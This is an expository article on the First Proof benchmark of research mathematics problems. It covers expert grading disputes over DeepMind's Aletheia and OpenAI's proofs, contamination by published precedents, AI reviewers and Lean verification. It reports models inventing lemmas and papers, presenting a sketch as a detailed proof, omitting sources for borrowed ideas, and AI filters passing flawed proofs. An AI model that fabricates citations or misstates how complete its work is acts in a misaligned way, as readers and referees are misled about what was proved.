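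In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert explains that a proof needing minor revisions has "minor flaws, details to be cleaned up", but is "essentially correct". Gilbert, who contributed a problem to the organisers' second round, admitted forgetting what the next grade down, major revisions, was supposed to cover. Scientific American called the boundary between the two grades "somewhat murky", and it left the second round's final scores slightly uncertain.

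The standard leaves room for judgment because the length of a gap is a poor guide to how serious it is. A specialist may fill in a missing page by routine work, whereas ChatGPT's proof of problem 2 failed because of a single false claim. Granville discusses some flawed proofs that mathematicians later corrected because the overall plan was robust, and others that nobody could save. A referee has to guess which kind a proof is before anyone has tried to repair it.

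### What problem 8 asks

Mohammed Abouzaid's problem 8 is about surfaces in four-dimensional space, where each point has coordinates (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). A parallelogram whose sides are the vectors u and v casts one shadow on the x₁y₁-plane and another on the x₂y₂-plane. The quantity ω(u, v) is the sum of the two shadows' areas, each counted as positive or negative depending on its orientation.

A plane is Lagrangian if ω is zero for every pair of vectors in it. The x₁x₂-plane is Lagrangian because parallelograms in it cast shadows with no area. The x₁y₁-plane is not, since a unit square in it gives ω = 1. A smooth surface is Lagrangian if all its tangent planes are.

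A polyhedral Lagrangian surface consists of flat polygons that each lie in a Lagrangian plane and meet along their edges. Abouzaid asked whether one can always smooth such a surface, keeping it Lagrangian, if exactly four polygons meet at every corner, and the answer is yes. A solution needs a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces Kₜ that approach the polygonal one as t goes to 0. Hamiltonian motions, the kind that energy functions generate in classical mechanics, must carry the surfaces in the family into one another.

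### Easy corners and hard edges

Smoothing a single corner takes only linear algebra. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ be the directions of the four edges at the corner, in order around it. Neighbouring edges border the same Lagrangian polygon, so ω(r₁, r₂), ω(r₂, r₃), ω(r₃, r₄) and ω(r₄, r₁) are all zero.

Suppose the four directions span the whole space. Then ω(r₁, r₃) can't be zero too, because ω(r₁, v) would then be zero for every vector v, which is true only if r₁ is the zero vector. The same argument shows that ω(r₂, r₄) is nonzero. The space therefore splits into two planes, one containing r₁ and r₃ and the other containing r₂ and r₄, and ω is zero for any pair of vectors from different planes.

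For example, r₁ and r₃ could point along the x₁ and y₁ axes, and r₂ and r₄ along the x₂ and y₂ axes. Each point of the surface near this corner then combines a point on an L-shaped line in the x₁y₁-plane with a point on an L-shaped line in the x₂y₂-plane. Replacing each L with a smooth curve makes the surface smooth. The surface is Lagrangian for any choice of curves because each tangent plane contains one direction from each of the two planes. If the four edge directions don't span the whole space, the corner is either already flat or part of a straight crease, which is easier to smooth.

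The hard part is joining the smoothed corners. Rounding a corner also rounds the nearby part of each edge that meets it, giving that part a curved cross-section. The corner at the other end of the edge usually produces a different curve, so the solver has to turn one curve into the other along the edge while keeping the surface Lagrangian.

Both of the best answers in the organisers' tests failed at this step. One assumed that the regions around the edges and the corners don't overlap. In the other, the model smoothed the corners first, which changed the shape of the surface near the edges, so the procedure it then applied to the edges no longer worked.

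According to comments released by Abouzaid and colleagues, the repairs he thought possible would take "significant computations of changes of coordinates", which would become extremely burdensome in any more general setting. His own proof avoids most of these computations, and he expected experts to extend it readily to other spaces and higher dimensions. The organisers did not count problem 8 as solved by the public models, so a repairable proof was not enough for them.

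### How the vote reached five to two

Both versions of Aletheia produced a proof of problem 8, and Google DeepMind rated both correct in its email of February 13. Three experts had approved version A's proof after a quick look, and three outside specialists in symplectic geometry had approved version B's.

After a closer reading, Feng and colleagues changed their verdict on Version A's proof to "inadequate". One expert found it "sketchy in some important places", with gaps that were "arguably errors". Another now thought it "a bit short of correct" but not far off.

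A mathematician inside Google had reservations about version B's proof, so the team asked for more opinions. It ended up with seven, from four specialists in symplectic geometry and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five accepted the proof, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field considered it incomplete.

The early approvals deserve less weight than the later ones, since version A's proof had also started with three approvals. If the three specialists who accepted version B's proof in the end were the same three who had approved it before the deadline, the four opinions that followed split two to two. However, the team sought more opinions after it already had unanimous approval, and it published the result.

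DeepMind's automatic filter labelled each proof correct, wrong or fixable, and rewrote the fixable ones. It labelled both proofs of problem 8 correct, although its instructions defined a correct solution as one that "is flawless, completely rigorous, and requires no changes". It therefore revised neither of them, though it did revise version A's proof of problem 5.

### Did the experts disagree about the mathematics?

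Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven experts essentially agreed on the mathematics and differed only over what "publishable after minor revisions" means. None reported an error, but most found parts of the last two steps vague. Most of those who accepted the proof still thought it needed revision before publication.

The published comments fit this explanation. One expert who accepted the proof wrote that it wasn't perfect, but "I think it's reasonable to count it as a correct proof". Another, who did not accept it, called it "fair to object that more detail is needed" where the smoothed corners are joined. Both experts could be right. But DeepMind chose these quotations as representative, and outsiders can't check them against the full reviews.

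The explanation also assumes that one can separate the mathematics from the standard. Whether a revision is minor depends on how hard the missing argument is, which is a mathematical question. Experts who agree about everything written in the proof can still disagree about that. If this were the main cause of the split, one might expect specialists, who can fill the gap more easily, to accept the proof more often. Three of the four specialists and two of the three others accepted it, which is no clear difference, though one would be hard to detect with only seven people.

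At the hard step of the proof, Aletheia B did considerably more than the public models. It described the cross-sections at both ends of an edge as curves in a single plane that depends only on the edge, which avoids a conflict between coordinates chosen at different corners. An area-preserving motion then turns one curve into the other along the edge. This motion alone would stop the surface from being Lagrangian, so Aletheia B also shifted the surface in the one remaining direction by an amount that cancels the unwanted part of ω, and the proof includes the calculation. An expert who summarized the proof for DeepMind called the method "overkill but fine".

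One gap concerns where this transition takes place. Read literally, the proof has it run along the whole edge, including the ends, where the smoothed corners already are. Aletheia B turned the motion off only "in small neighborhoods of the endpoints", and didn't require those neighbourhoods to contain the smoothed corners. Adding that requirement solves the problem, and it can be met because Aletheia B had made each smoothed region smaller than half the length of the shortest edge.

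The last step has a larger gap. Hamiltonian motions can connect the surfaces Kₜ only if every closed loop on the surface sweeps out a total ω-area of zero as t changes. A growing circle in the x₁y₁-plane fails this test because it sweeps out the ring between its old and new positions. Aletheia B's explanation for the zero total was that each local change had been balanced. The same expert called this explanation "sketchy to say the least".

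A short argument can fill this gap too. Aletheia B chose each rounded curve so that the area it cuts off on one side of the bend equals the area it adds on the other. One can slide any loop to avoid the corners and cross each edge near an end, where the cross-section is one of these balanced curves. Smoothing then leaves the loop's area unchanged at every crossing, so the loop sweeps out zero total area.

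Neither repair needs a new idea, which supports the majority's view, but the minority also has a reasonable case. The corners are the easy part of problem 8, and a proof ought to be most rigorous where the problem is hardest. Minor revisions also assume an author who can make them. DeepMind's rules kept anyone from asking Aletheia for more detail, so any expert who filled the gaps while reading was doing part of Aletheia's work.

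The five-to-two split in favour of problem 8 seems about right under the standard DeepMind announced, because the missing arguments are short and the main construction works. Under a stricter rule that judged only the text as Aletheia wrote it, the problem would not count.

OpenAI also attempted problem 8. Its proof takes up about 14 pages of its collection of attempts and gives the right answer, but OpenAI never listed it among the proofs it believed were correct. Alfieri and Novak (2026), two mathematicians at the University of Georgia, also used language models to approach the problem. In *Research Report*, they presented "some constructions in Polyhedral Symplectic Topology suggested by A.I."

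### Problem 5: the right theorem with a sketchy proof

Andrew Blumberg's problem 5 comes from equivariant topology, which studies spaces together with their symmetries. It concerns G-spectra, which are roughly generalised spaces on which a finite group G acts. Topologists often sort such objects by the lowest dimension in which anything interesting happens, which is 6 for a 6-dimensional sphere. Symmetries complicate the sorting because the part of an object that they leave fixed often has a lower dimension than the whole.

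The slice filtration sorts G-spectra into levels, and its building blocks are spheres whose coordinates the group G permutes. Blumberg's version adds a "transfer system", a rule that sets which permutations are allowed. The solver had to define the filtration for any such rule, then state and prove a test for whether a G-spectrum belongs to level n. The test had to use the spectrum's "geometric fixed points", which capture the part that each subgroup H of G leaves fixed.

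For each H, the test uses a whole number d, the size of the largest set that H can permute under the rule so that any point can move to any other. An object belongs to level n exactly when, for every H, the part fixed by H has nothing below dimension n/d, rounded up.

Suppose a group has just one symmetry besides the identity, and that symmetry acts on a 6-dimensional sphere by swapping the coordinates in three pairs. The points it fixes form a 3-dimensional sphere. If the rule allows swaps, d is 2 for the whole group, and the sphere belongs to level 6 because 6/2 = 3. If the rule forbids them, d is 1, and the sphere reaches only level 3.

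ChatGPT and Gemini had both found essentially this theorem in the organisers' tests. Their proofs, like Blumberg's own proof with Hill and Lawson, followed the outline of an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall. But ChatGPT used a notion from that paper without defining it and left necessary conditions out of some statements. Blumberg called Gemini's proof of one direction of the theorem "more of a sketch than an argument".

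Blumberg told Columbia News that the proofs had "various small errors" and that he would consider them "a good start" from a graduate student. Small errors sound fixable with minor revisions, although a sketch of half the theorem probably needs more. He also said in the interview that the models could "completely solve" two of the ten problems. "Completely solve" may be a stricter test than DeepMind's, in which case the gap between the organisers' count of two and DeepMind's count of six partly reflects a difference in grading.

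### Invented citations

Other runs on problem 5 were much worse because they relied on lemmas or papers that don't exist. Blumberg mentions only one invented paper in his written comments, but he told Columbia News that "a bunch of them" had invented whole papers, so there may have been more.

A missing statement number, like the two in Aletheia's proof of problem 2, is a small flaw if the source is real. An invented lemma leaves a step unproved, and the step may be false. If the model cites an invented source for the entire theorem, it hasn't proved anything.

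### An older meaning of a term

Aletheia A's proof of problem 5 used the modern meaning of "slice filtration", and DeepMind's experts accepted it. They set aside Aletheia B's proof, which used the older meaning, although they agreed that the question was ambiguous.

Problem 5 asked the solver to produce the definition, so knowing which version topologists now use was arguably part of the task. Still, it seems harsh to fail an answer based on the other reading of an ambiguous question. An autonomous system also had no way to settle the matter by asking Blumberg, as a mathematician could have done.

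The decision didn't affect DeepMind's combined total of six, because version A's proof already covered problem 5. But if version B's argument was valid and the experts had accepted the older meaning, version B would have solved six problems by itself, counting problem 8.

### OpenAI's proof of problem 5

OpenAI's model defined the filtration differently from the organisers. Blumberg and his co-authors used every permutation the rule allows, while the model used only copies of the largest one for each subgroup. The two definitions still sort the objects in the same way, because the model's theorem gives the same test as Aletheia A's, and Aletheia A started from the organisers' choice of building blocks. A grader who compared the definitions line by line might have marked the difference as a mistake.

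The proof contains a real but harmless error. The model used what it called a "standard double-coset formula" to find the fixed part of a certain kind of object, but this formula counts too many copies. For the group with one symmetry besides the identity, it can give four copies of a sphere instead of two. The proof needs only the dimension of the spheres, which doesn't depend on the number of copies, so the conclusion still follows. The last line also refers to the main theorem by the wrong equation number. A referee would ask for both errors to be corrected but would have little reason to reject the proof over them.

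The rest of the argument closely resembles Aletheia A's, which specialists accepted. Both proofs check the test on the building blocks, then work from smaller groups to larger ones. This similarity adds some support for OpenAI's claim, which otherwise rests on the company's confidence and Howlett's remark on the podcast.

### Leaving the details to the literature

OpenAI's attempt at problem 1 raises the question of how much a proof can leave to other papers. Martin Hairer had asked whether a certain measure from quantum field theory keeps the same sets of probability zero after a shift by a smooth function. The official solution, by Hairer and Jacopo Peroni, shows that it does not, by finding a property that holds with probability 1 for the original measure and probability 0 for the shifted one. OpenAI's model reached the same conclusion with a very similar property.

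To show that the original measure has the property, the model relied on a proposition it called "a convenient repackaging of standard fixed–time estimates". It wrote that these estimates were "scattered in the literature", and its citations were mostly to whole sections of long papers. A grader would have to find the estimates, convert them to the same conventions and confirm that they fit together.

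Hairer and Peroni also rely heavily on published results. They usually cite a numbered lemma, but for one convergence result they write "This is by now standard" and point to a section. Readers can more easily trust that remark from Hairer, who developed much of the theory, than from a model that might call any result standard.

None of the main counts includes problem 1. If a specialist confirmed that the estimates combine as described in the model's answer, the pooled count would rise from eight to nine.

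## Does a proof count if its main idea was already published?

Public models solved only problems 9 and 10, and both had close published precedents. Problem 9 extends a theorem that its author published in 2024, and the main idea in the models' answers to problem 10 dates from 2016 or earlier. But a precedent didn't guarantee success, since a sketch of the solution to problem 1 was on its author's website and none of the main counts of solved problems includes that problem.

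### Problem 9: a published theorem with one more index

Joe Kileel's problem 9 starts with n 3 × 4 matrices, where n is at least 5. If you choose four of them in order, with repeats allowed, and take one row from each, the rows form a 4 × 4 matrix with a determinant. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to pick the rows, so each choice of four matrices gives a block of 81 determinants. Five matrices give 5⁴ = 625 blocks.

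Suppose someone multiplies each block by its own scale factor. The factors are consistent if each one is a product of four numbers, one for the matrix in each position. With only two positions, the factors can be written in a table. If the first row is 2 and 4 and the second is 3 and 6, they are consistent because each factor is a row number (2 or 3) times a column number (1 or 2). If the 6 were a 7, no choice of row and column numbers would produce the table.

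Kileel asked whether there are polynomial equations in the scaled numbers that hold exactly when the factors are consistent. The equations must not depend on the original matrices, and their degrees must not grow with n.

Such equations exist, and they come from arranging all the numbers in a table. The table has 3n rows, one for each possible first row of the determinant, and 27n³ columns, one for each choice of the other three rows. For n = 5 it is 15 by 3,375. A determinant is the sum of the four entries in its first row, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the other three rows. Every row of the table is therefore a combination of the same four rows, so any 5 × 5 piece of the table has determinant zero. Consistent factors only multiply whole rows and whole columns, so those determinants stay zero. Setting them to zero gives equations of degree 5 for every n, and three more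 tables, one for each of the other positions, give the rest.

It is harder to show that inconsistent factors always violate one of these equations. Kileel looked at particular 5 × 5 pieces. After some simplifying, the determinant of the first is a nonzero number times λ(λ − λ′), where λ and λ′ are two of the scale factors. The determinant has to be zero and λ is not, so λ and λ′ must be equal. Three steps like this determine all the factors. He checked by computer, on random matrices, that the number in front isn't always zero.

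The best answer in the organisers' tests used the same equations but a different proof. The model treated rescaling as a motion on a Grassmannian, a space whose points are subspaces of a fixed dimension. It argued that only a one-parameter family of rescalings leaves a typical subspace in place, and deduced that the factors must be consistent. In the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues released, Kileel called the last part "somewhat fidgety".

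The Aletheia proof that Feng and colleagues printed uses a third method. Each matrix gives a three-dimensional subspace of a space with at most four dimensions, so any two of these subspaces share at least a plane. Comparing the factors on that plane shows that replacing one matrix with another changes the factors by a fixed ratio.

Kileel's 2024 paper with Miao and Lerman contains the corresponding theorem for arrays with three indices instead of four. He wrote that finding and understanding the paper would give a model a "warm-start". Howlett made the precedent sound closer, reporting that a nearly identical proof "turned out to already exist".

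It is unclear whether the model used the 2024 paper. The best answer came from the prompt that told it not to search the web, but it could have learned the theorem in training. Its proof differs from Kileel's, but this is weak evidence either way, because Kileel's new proof was secret and no model could have copied it. Comparing the model's proof with the one in the 2024 paper would be more informative. The precedent did not make the problem easy, since some runs found no suitable equations. Kileel thought those runs had become confused about the setup partway through.

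### Problem 10: a large system with missing data

Tamara Kolda's problem 10 is to find an algorithm. The data form a tensor, a table with more than two directions, such as measurements sorted by patient, substance and time, and many of the entries are missing. A common way to analyse such data is to approximate the table by a sum of r simple patterns, working on one direction at a time. In problem 10, the patterns vary smoothly along the current direction, as they might over time, and the table samples that direction at n points. This gives nr equations in nr unknowns, built from the q known entries.

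Take n = 100, r = 10 and q = 10,000. There are then 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, and solving them directly takes about (nr)³ = 10⁹ operations. Writing the equations out in the first place is even more expensive, at about qn²r² = 10¹⁰ operations. (These formulas and the ones below ignore constant factors.)

Kolda asked for a solution using the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in steps. Each step needs only the product of the system's matrix with a vector, which a good algorithm can calculate without writing out the matrix. The preconditioner, a rough version of the matrix that is easy to invert, reduces the number of steps.

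In the official solution, by Kolda and Johannes Brust, each step takes about qnr = 10⁷ operations. A hundred steps plus the preparation would take about a tenth as many operations as the direct method. One lemma in the solution wrongly gives a lower count, q(r + n), for half of the work in each step. The lemma's formula multiplies a q × n matrix by an n × r matrix, which takes qnr operations. The error doesn't affect the final total, which uses the correct count.

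Each step needs far fewer operations than the official method uses. For every known entry, that method multiplies one row of a 100 × 100 matrix by a 100 × 10 matrix. This takes 1,000 operations, so 10,000 known entries take 10 million. But the first matrix has only 100 rows, so the method repeats each multiplication about 100 times. Doing each one once takes 100,000 operations. Looking up the right result for each known entry and finishing the calculation takes about another 100,000.

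Aletheia B used this shortcut. Aletheia A went further and combined all the known entries that share a sampling point into one 10 × 10 matrix before the first step, so the amount of computation per step no longer depends on the amount of data.

| Method | Cost of one step | With n = 100, r = 10, q = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Official solution | qnr | 10,000,000 |
| Aletheia B | qr + n²r | 200,000 |
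| Aletheia A | n²r + nr² | 110,000 |

### The idea from 2016

Kolda wrote that the best answer from the public models had an insight that was "obvious in hindsight" but that she had not seen herself. She explains in her essay that she suspected a common source because the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini resembled each other, but neither answer cited one. She searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick* (2016).

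The Kronecker product of two matrices is a much larger matrix, made by multiplying each entry of the first by the whole of the second. For two 100 × 100 matrices, it has 100 million entries. An old result called Roth's column lemma, or the vec trick, gives the product of this matrix with a vector using only two multiplications of 100 × 100 matrices, or about 2 million operations. The 2016 paper extends the trick to cases that need only some of the rows and columns of the Kronecker product, as happens when data are missing.

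Researchers in machine learning knew the extended trick well. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020), a paper about predictions for pairs of objects, restates it as a theorem and credits it to Airola and Pahikkala. If the data cover 10,000 pairs, drawn from 100 objects of one kind and 100 of another, the trick reduces a multiplication from about 100 million operations to 2 million.

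Kolda cautioned that the 2016 paper might not be the only source. The models also may not have taken the idea from any particular paper. If an insight is obvious in hindsight, two systems could reach it separately and give similar answers. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a model remembered the trick or worked it out independently.

### Google's answers to problem 10

Google DeepMind's email of February 13 marked the answer to problem 10 from version A of Aletheia as incorrect because of a miscommunication between one expert and the paper's lead author, which the team later corrected. The experts reassessed the answer and agreed that it was right. They preferred it to version B's answer because its steps don't depend on q.

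Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff had the public Gemini 3 Deep Think combine its two strongest answers. The resulting document compares two algorithms. One combines the data in advance, as Aletheia A did. The other goes through all the known entries at every step but needs only one multiplication by the large smoothing matrix instead of two. The model recommended the first for large datasets.

That advice depends on q and the number of steps. With q = 10,000, the first algorithm needs about 2 million operations to combine the data and build the preconditioner, while Aletheia B's preparation takes 200,000. If both methods need the same number of steps, the first algorithm makes up the difference after roughly 20, because each of its steps takes fewer operations. With a million known entries, each of Aletheia B's steps would take about 10 million operations, while each of the first algorithm's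 would still take 110,000.

Feng and colleagues printed two answers to problem 10, version B's and the guided one, and neither cites any literature. DeepMind's automatic filter had instructions to check that citations were precise, but such a check can't detect missing citations, and the filter passed version B's answer without changes.

### Problem 1: a sketch was not enough

Martin Hairer had posted a note on his homepage that stated the answer to problem 1 and gave a very short sketch of the proof. In the organisers' tests, ChatGPT quoted the note and claimed it contained a detailed proof. Hairer objected that nobody in the field would accept a result based on a rough sketch in an unpublished note, and that the prompt had asked for the standards of published mathematics.

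ChatGPT scored nothing on Problem 1 because the organisers required a proof. The problem is a yes-or-no question, so if they had graded only the final answer, ChatGPT would have scored a point for looking it up.

The answer is hard to guess from general principles because three dimensions is the borderline case for whether the measure keeps its sets of probability zero after a shift. Hairer found other runs that falsely assumed the measure is equivalent to the simpler free field measure. This would have been true in two dimensions.

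Hairer and Jacopo Peroni's official solution includes a tempting argument that gives the right answer but isn't a proof. The argument uses a formula for the density of the shifted measure relative to the original. One term in the formula grows without limit, which suggests that the two measures are concentrated on disjoint sets. One flaw is that a formula can grow without limit even when the measures it describes converge. An example is the sequence of probability densities on the interval from 0 to 1 proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)). As n grows, the peaks get higher without limit but also closer together. The probability of any fixed part of the interval approaches the length of that part, so the measures approach the uniform one.

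Someone who knows the answer and a plausible reason for it therefore still has most of the proof to work out. Even OpenAI's attempt, the most developed one known, relies on other papers for central estimates.

### How the precedents got into the test

The organisers had tried to prevent contamination. They stated in their announcement that nobody had ever made the answers public, online or in a talk. Hairer's note is an exception, though it fell far short of a proof. The organisers also asked readers to point out any contamination the organisers had missed.

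Their main safeguard was to try candidate problems on the models and see whether an existing answer turned up. This works poorly when the precedent is an idea rather than an answer, especially if it comes from another field with its own vocabulary. Kolda, a tensor specialist, didn't know that work on pairwise predictions contained the trick she needed. She found it with a search phrase that describes the models' solution, so she would have had little reason to try that phrase beforehand.

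For the second round, the organisers also looked for similar existing proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues reported in June that they had dropped two candidate problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because a model's search found a paper from which it followed quickly. Problem 9 might not have passed that screening.

### Search or problem solving?

The organisers worried that a test like theirs might measure search instead of problem solving. They wrote in the announcement that the two are hard to separate, and Abouzaid told Howlett that they wanted problems that need some originality, not just a mixture of standard techniques. Problems 9 and 10 need the least originality of the ten. The second round fits the same pattern, since Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results.

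Turning off web search wouldn't solve this, because the 2016 and 2024 papers were both old enough to have been in the models' training data.

Finding a known idea and adapting it is a large part of research. Daniel Litt told Howlett, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." The organisers' own solutions also build on earlier work. Hairer and Peroni say that their proof of problem 1 "relies strongly" on ideas from an earlier paper. Blumberg's proof of problem 5 follows the outline of one by Hill and Yarnall, and Spielman's proof of problem 6 adapts a method he had helped to invent. Kolda found the search itself useful and planned to borrow parts of the models' solution.

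Disqualifying problems 9 and 10 would reduce the organisers' count from two to zero, OpenAI's from five to three, DeepMind's from six to four and the pooled count from eight to six. But it would be hard to limit such a rule to those two problems. If a published main idea disqualifies a proof, problems 5 and 6 should be excluded too, which would reduce the pooled count to four. The official solutions to problems 5 and 6 would also fail the test.

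The organisers allowed the models to search the internet, and their definition of a solution doesn't require a new idea. Under that definition the solutions to problems 9 and 10 count, but they are weaker evidence that a model can solve a problem with no close precedent.

### Giving credit

The definition does require scholarship, and the answers to problem 10 clearly fall short of that requirement. Kolda wrote that the best one did not meet the standard for citations "but it was otherwise a good solution". The organisers counted it anyway, but their score would have been one if they had enforced their own rule.

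Feng and colleagues defended Aletheia's citations as normal for the literature, but their argument was about missing statement numbers and the kinds of sources that count. Omitting the source of the main idea is more serious. Kolda, who oversees publications for SIAM, a society of applied mathematicians, and handles author misconduct cases there, compared it to plagiarism in her essay.

When a human author leaves out a citation, how serious the omission is depends on what the author knew. An author who rediscovered a known trick has done nothing wrong, and a referee asks for the reference, but copying the trick and hiding the source is misconduct. With a model, there is usually no way to find out which is closer to what happened, and Kolda considers models' inability to give reliable sources for the ideas they use a "killer" problem.

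In the second round, several AI solutions to one problem closely followed an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it, reusing its wording, its invented terms and even the letters it used as labels. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they would have flagged the same text as plagiarism if it had come from a human. The referees for that round commented on novelty and attribution but gave the most weight to correctness.

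This seems the right order of priority for a count of solved problems. A missing reference doesn't make a proof false, and an editor can ask for it in a minor revision once someone knows what to cite. For problem 10, though, Kolda had to find the source, and a user who didn't know the field could easily have published the trick as new.

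## Could AI reviewers or proof assistants have settled the disputes?

Experts needed days to check the February proofs, and on problem 8 they still disagreed. Two kinds of software might have helped. A language model can read a proof and report errors, much as a referee does. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step mechanically, but only after someone has rewritten the proof in its formal language.

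### Google DeepMind's filter

DeepMind used an AI reviewer on its own entry. It gave each finished Aletheia proof to Gemini 3 Deep Think with a fixed prompt, which Feng and colleagues published. DeepMind instructed the model to act as a referee for a top journal, work out its own approach to the problem, and then go through the proof line by line. The model could pass a proof as correct, reject it as "wrong" if saving it would require rewriting its core approach, or call it "fixable" and correct it if the approach was sound but the text had minor errors or skipped steps.

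The two versions of Aletheia produced 13 proofs. The filter rejected one (version B's answer to problem 3), marked two as fixable, and passed the other ten unchanged. Experts later objected to three of the twelve that got through: version A's proofs of problems 7 and 8, and version B's proof of problem 5.

One of the two fixable proofs, Version A's proof of problem 7, relied on a false rule about Euler characteristics. The published text is the filter's rewrite, so the filter either missed the false rule in the draft or added it. The proof had also passed the part of Aletheia that checks drafts, and it was still wrong after two AI checks. The rewriting had probably made it look more careful.

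The filter also missed simpler flaws. It marked version A's proof of problem 2 correct despite the two citations without statement numbers, a flaw it had been prompted to look for.

### Checking one step at a time

Sun tested whether a stricter procedure would do better, using 21 proofs from First Proof. Ten were invalid: eight answers from the organisers' tests, OpenAI's proof of problem 2 and Aletheia A's proof of problem 7. The 11 valid ones were OpenAI's proofs of problems 4 and 6 and nine of Aletheia's proofs.

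Sun's method splits a proof into small steps and has the model write out each one in more detail. For each step, the model lists which facts the step uses from earlier in the proof, which it uses from outside, and what is routine. In Sun's example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational, one step is to conclude that a is even because a² is even. The facts from earlier in the proof are that a is a whole number and that a² is even. The outside fact is that any whole number with an even square is itself even.

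Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" only when each outside fact it uses has a proof or a precise source. To call a step "flawed", the model must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then re-examine that finding. The method accepts a proof when all its steps are verified. It rejects a proof when the re-examination confirms a flaw, or when five attempts in a row make no progress.

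Sun compared this with three simpler checks, running each method three times. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 8 | 7.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-by-step method | 10 | 8 |

Aletheia A's proof of problem 7 repeatedly passed all three simpler checks. The step-by-step method caught the error because it required a source for outside claims, including the false rule used in the proof.

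The method failed to verify three valid proofs: Aletheia B's proof of problem 7 and both of Aletheia's proofs of problem 10. On problem 7, it did not assume that the group consists of matrices, which specialists take for granted. In both proofs of problem 10, it flagged division by a matrix's diagonal entries, which the problem allows to be zero. Sun called such objections pedantic, since in practice these entries are positive. But according to ChatGPT's comparison on Althofer's website, the official solution adds a small positive term to guard against a similar difficulty, so a referee could reasonably have raised the point.

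These results are weak evidence that the method is reliable, because a checker that misses one invalid proof in five would still catch all ten in a sample like this about 11% of the time. The sentence-by-sentence check also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. With the extra structure, the checker caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one.

The proofs and the organisers' comments on them had also been online for months. Sun discarded runs with First Proof named in their logs, but a model can learn from material without naming it. When he simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, it gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs. He suspected that it had been trained on First Proof material.

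Even a fairly accurate reviewer can give misleading results when most proofs are wrong, as they were in February. If 10 of 100 submissions were valid, a reviewer with the rates Sun measured for GPT-5.4 would accept about 8 of the valid proofs and 21 of the 90 invalid ones, so nearly three-quarters of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Similarly, when DeepMind ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 problems left by Paul Erdős, an AI verifier approved 200 answers, of which only 63 were correct, according to *Designing an Agentic Tool for AI-Assisted Mathematical Proofs* (Wolz, 2026).

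An AI reviewer would not have settled the dispute over problem 8 either. Sun's method accepted Aletheia B's proof, while the simpler checks tended to reject it. His method also tests whether a model can expand each step, which is close to testing whether an expert could fill the gaps, but the minority objected that Aletheia had not filled them itself.

### What Lean guarantees

Leonardo de Moura created the proof assistant Lean in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean's purpose as easing a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can check everything. To use Lean, someone writes definitions, a statement and a proof in its language, usually building on a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the previous ones, however routine the step looks or confident the writing sounds.

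The kernel is rarely the weak point, but it can fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a one-screenshot bogus proof of the theorem that Lean marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

More often, Lean has checked less than a reader supposes. Users can leave a gap in a proof with a placeholder, or add a claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026), a case study of a contest problem, describes an AI-written file in which the verified part consisted of only four helper lemmas for parts of the argument. Readers can easily find the axioms and placeholders that a theorem depends on, but they have to use Lean to list them.

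Axioms matter for First Proof because research papers rely on published theorems, which are much easier to add as axioms than to formalize. If someone had added the false "standard" result from ChatGPT's proof of problem 2 as an axiom, the rest of the proof might well have passed. Lean would still have helped by identifying the claim for a specialist to check.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. Problem 6 asks for one constant c > 0 that works for every graph. If someone wrote the statement so that c could depend on the graph, they could take c = 1/n for a graph with n points. The required size cεn would then be ε, which is at most 1, so a set with a single point would be enough. Lean would correctly verify this proof in a few lines, but the proof wouldn't answer Spielman's question. The AI systems made the same kind of mistake on problem 2 when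 they let W depend on π.

Misreadings like this are common. Wolz reported that 50 of the 63 correct answers in DeepMind's Erdős study addressed the wrong question. He also noted that Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for writing Lean proofs, had produced verified proofs of weaker versions of the intended problems. He concluded that formal verification is "necessary but insufficient".

### Lean in the first round

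Wolz wrote that on February 12, while he and Althofer were working on First Proof. In their diary, they marked their answers to problems 2 and 7 as "checked by Aristotle", but neither answer solved its problem. In problem 2, their W depended on π. For problem 7, the draft examined in ChatGPT's comparison assumed that the universal cover has no holes even when measured with integer coefficients, a stronger condition than Weinberger's.

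The diary doesn't specify what Aristotle checked, but Wolz (2026) wrote in *Multi-Agent Strategy for Solving Research-Level Mathematics* that the pair used it selectively, on key lemmas or technical steps that they could translate into Lean. Aristotle may therefore have verified a lemma inside an answer to the wrong question. A reader who saw only the label could easily have assumed that it covered the whole proof.

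Other incorrect submissions also claimed Lean verification. The Singapore preprint made the boldest such claim, for eight complete proofs. Verifying problems 1 and 3 alone would have meant defining a measure from quantum field theory and a family of specialized polynomials in Lean, then proving hard theorems about them, all within eight days.

Tom de Groot did produce a formal proof for one problem, problem 9, which is about matrices, determinants and polynomials. Mathlib covers all three well. The proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but Kileel had already proved the theorem and nobody disputed it. A formal proof confirms an AI's written argument only if it follows that argument, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

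### Why most of the problems were hard to state

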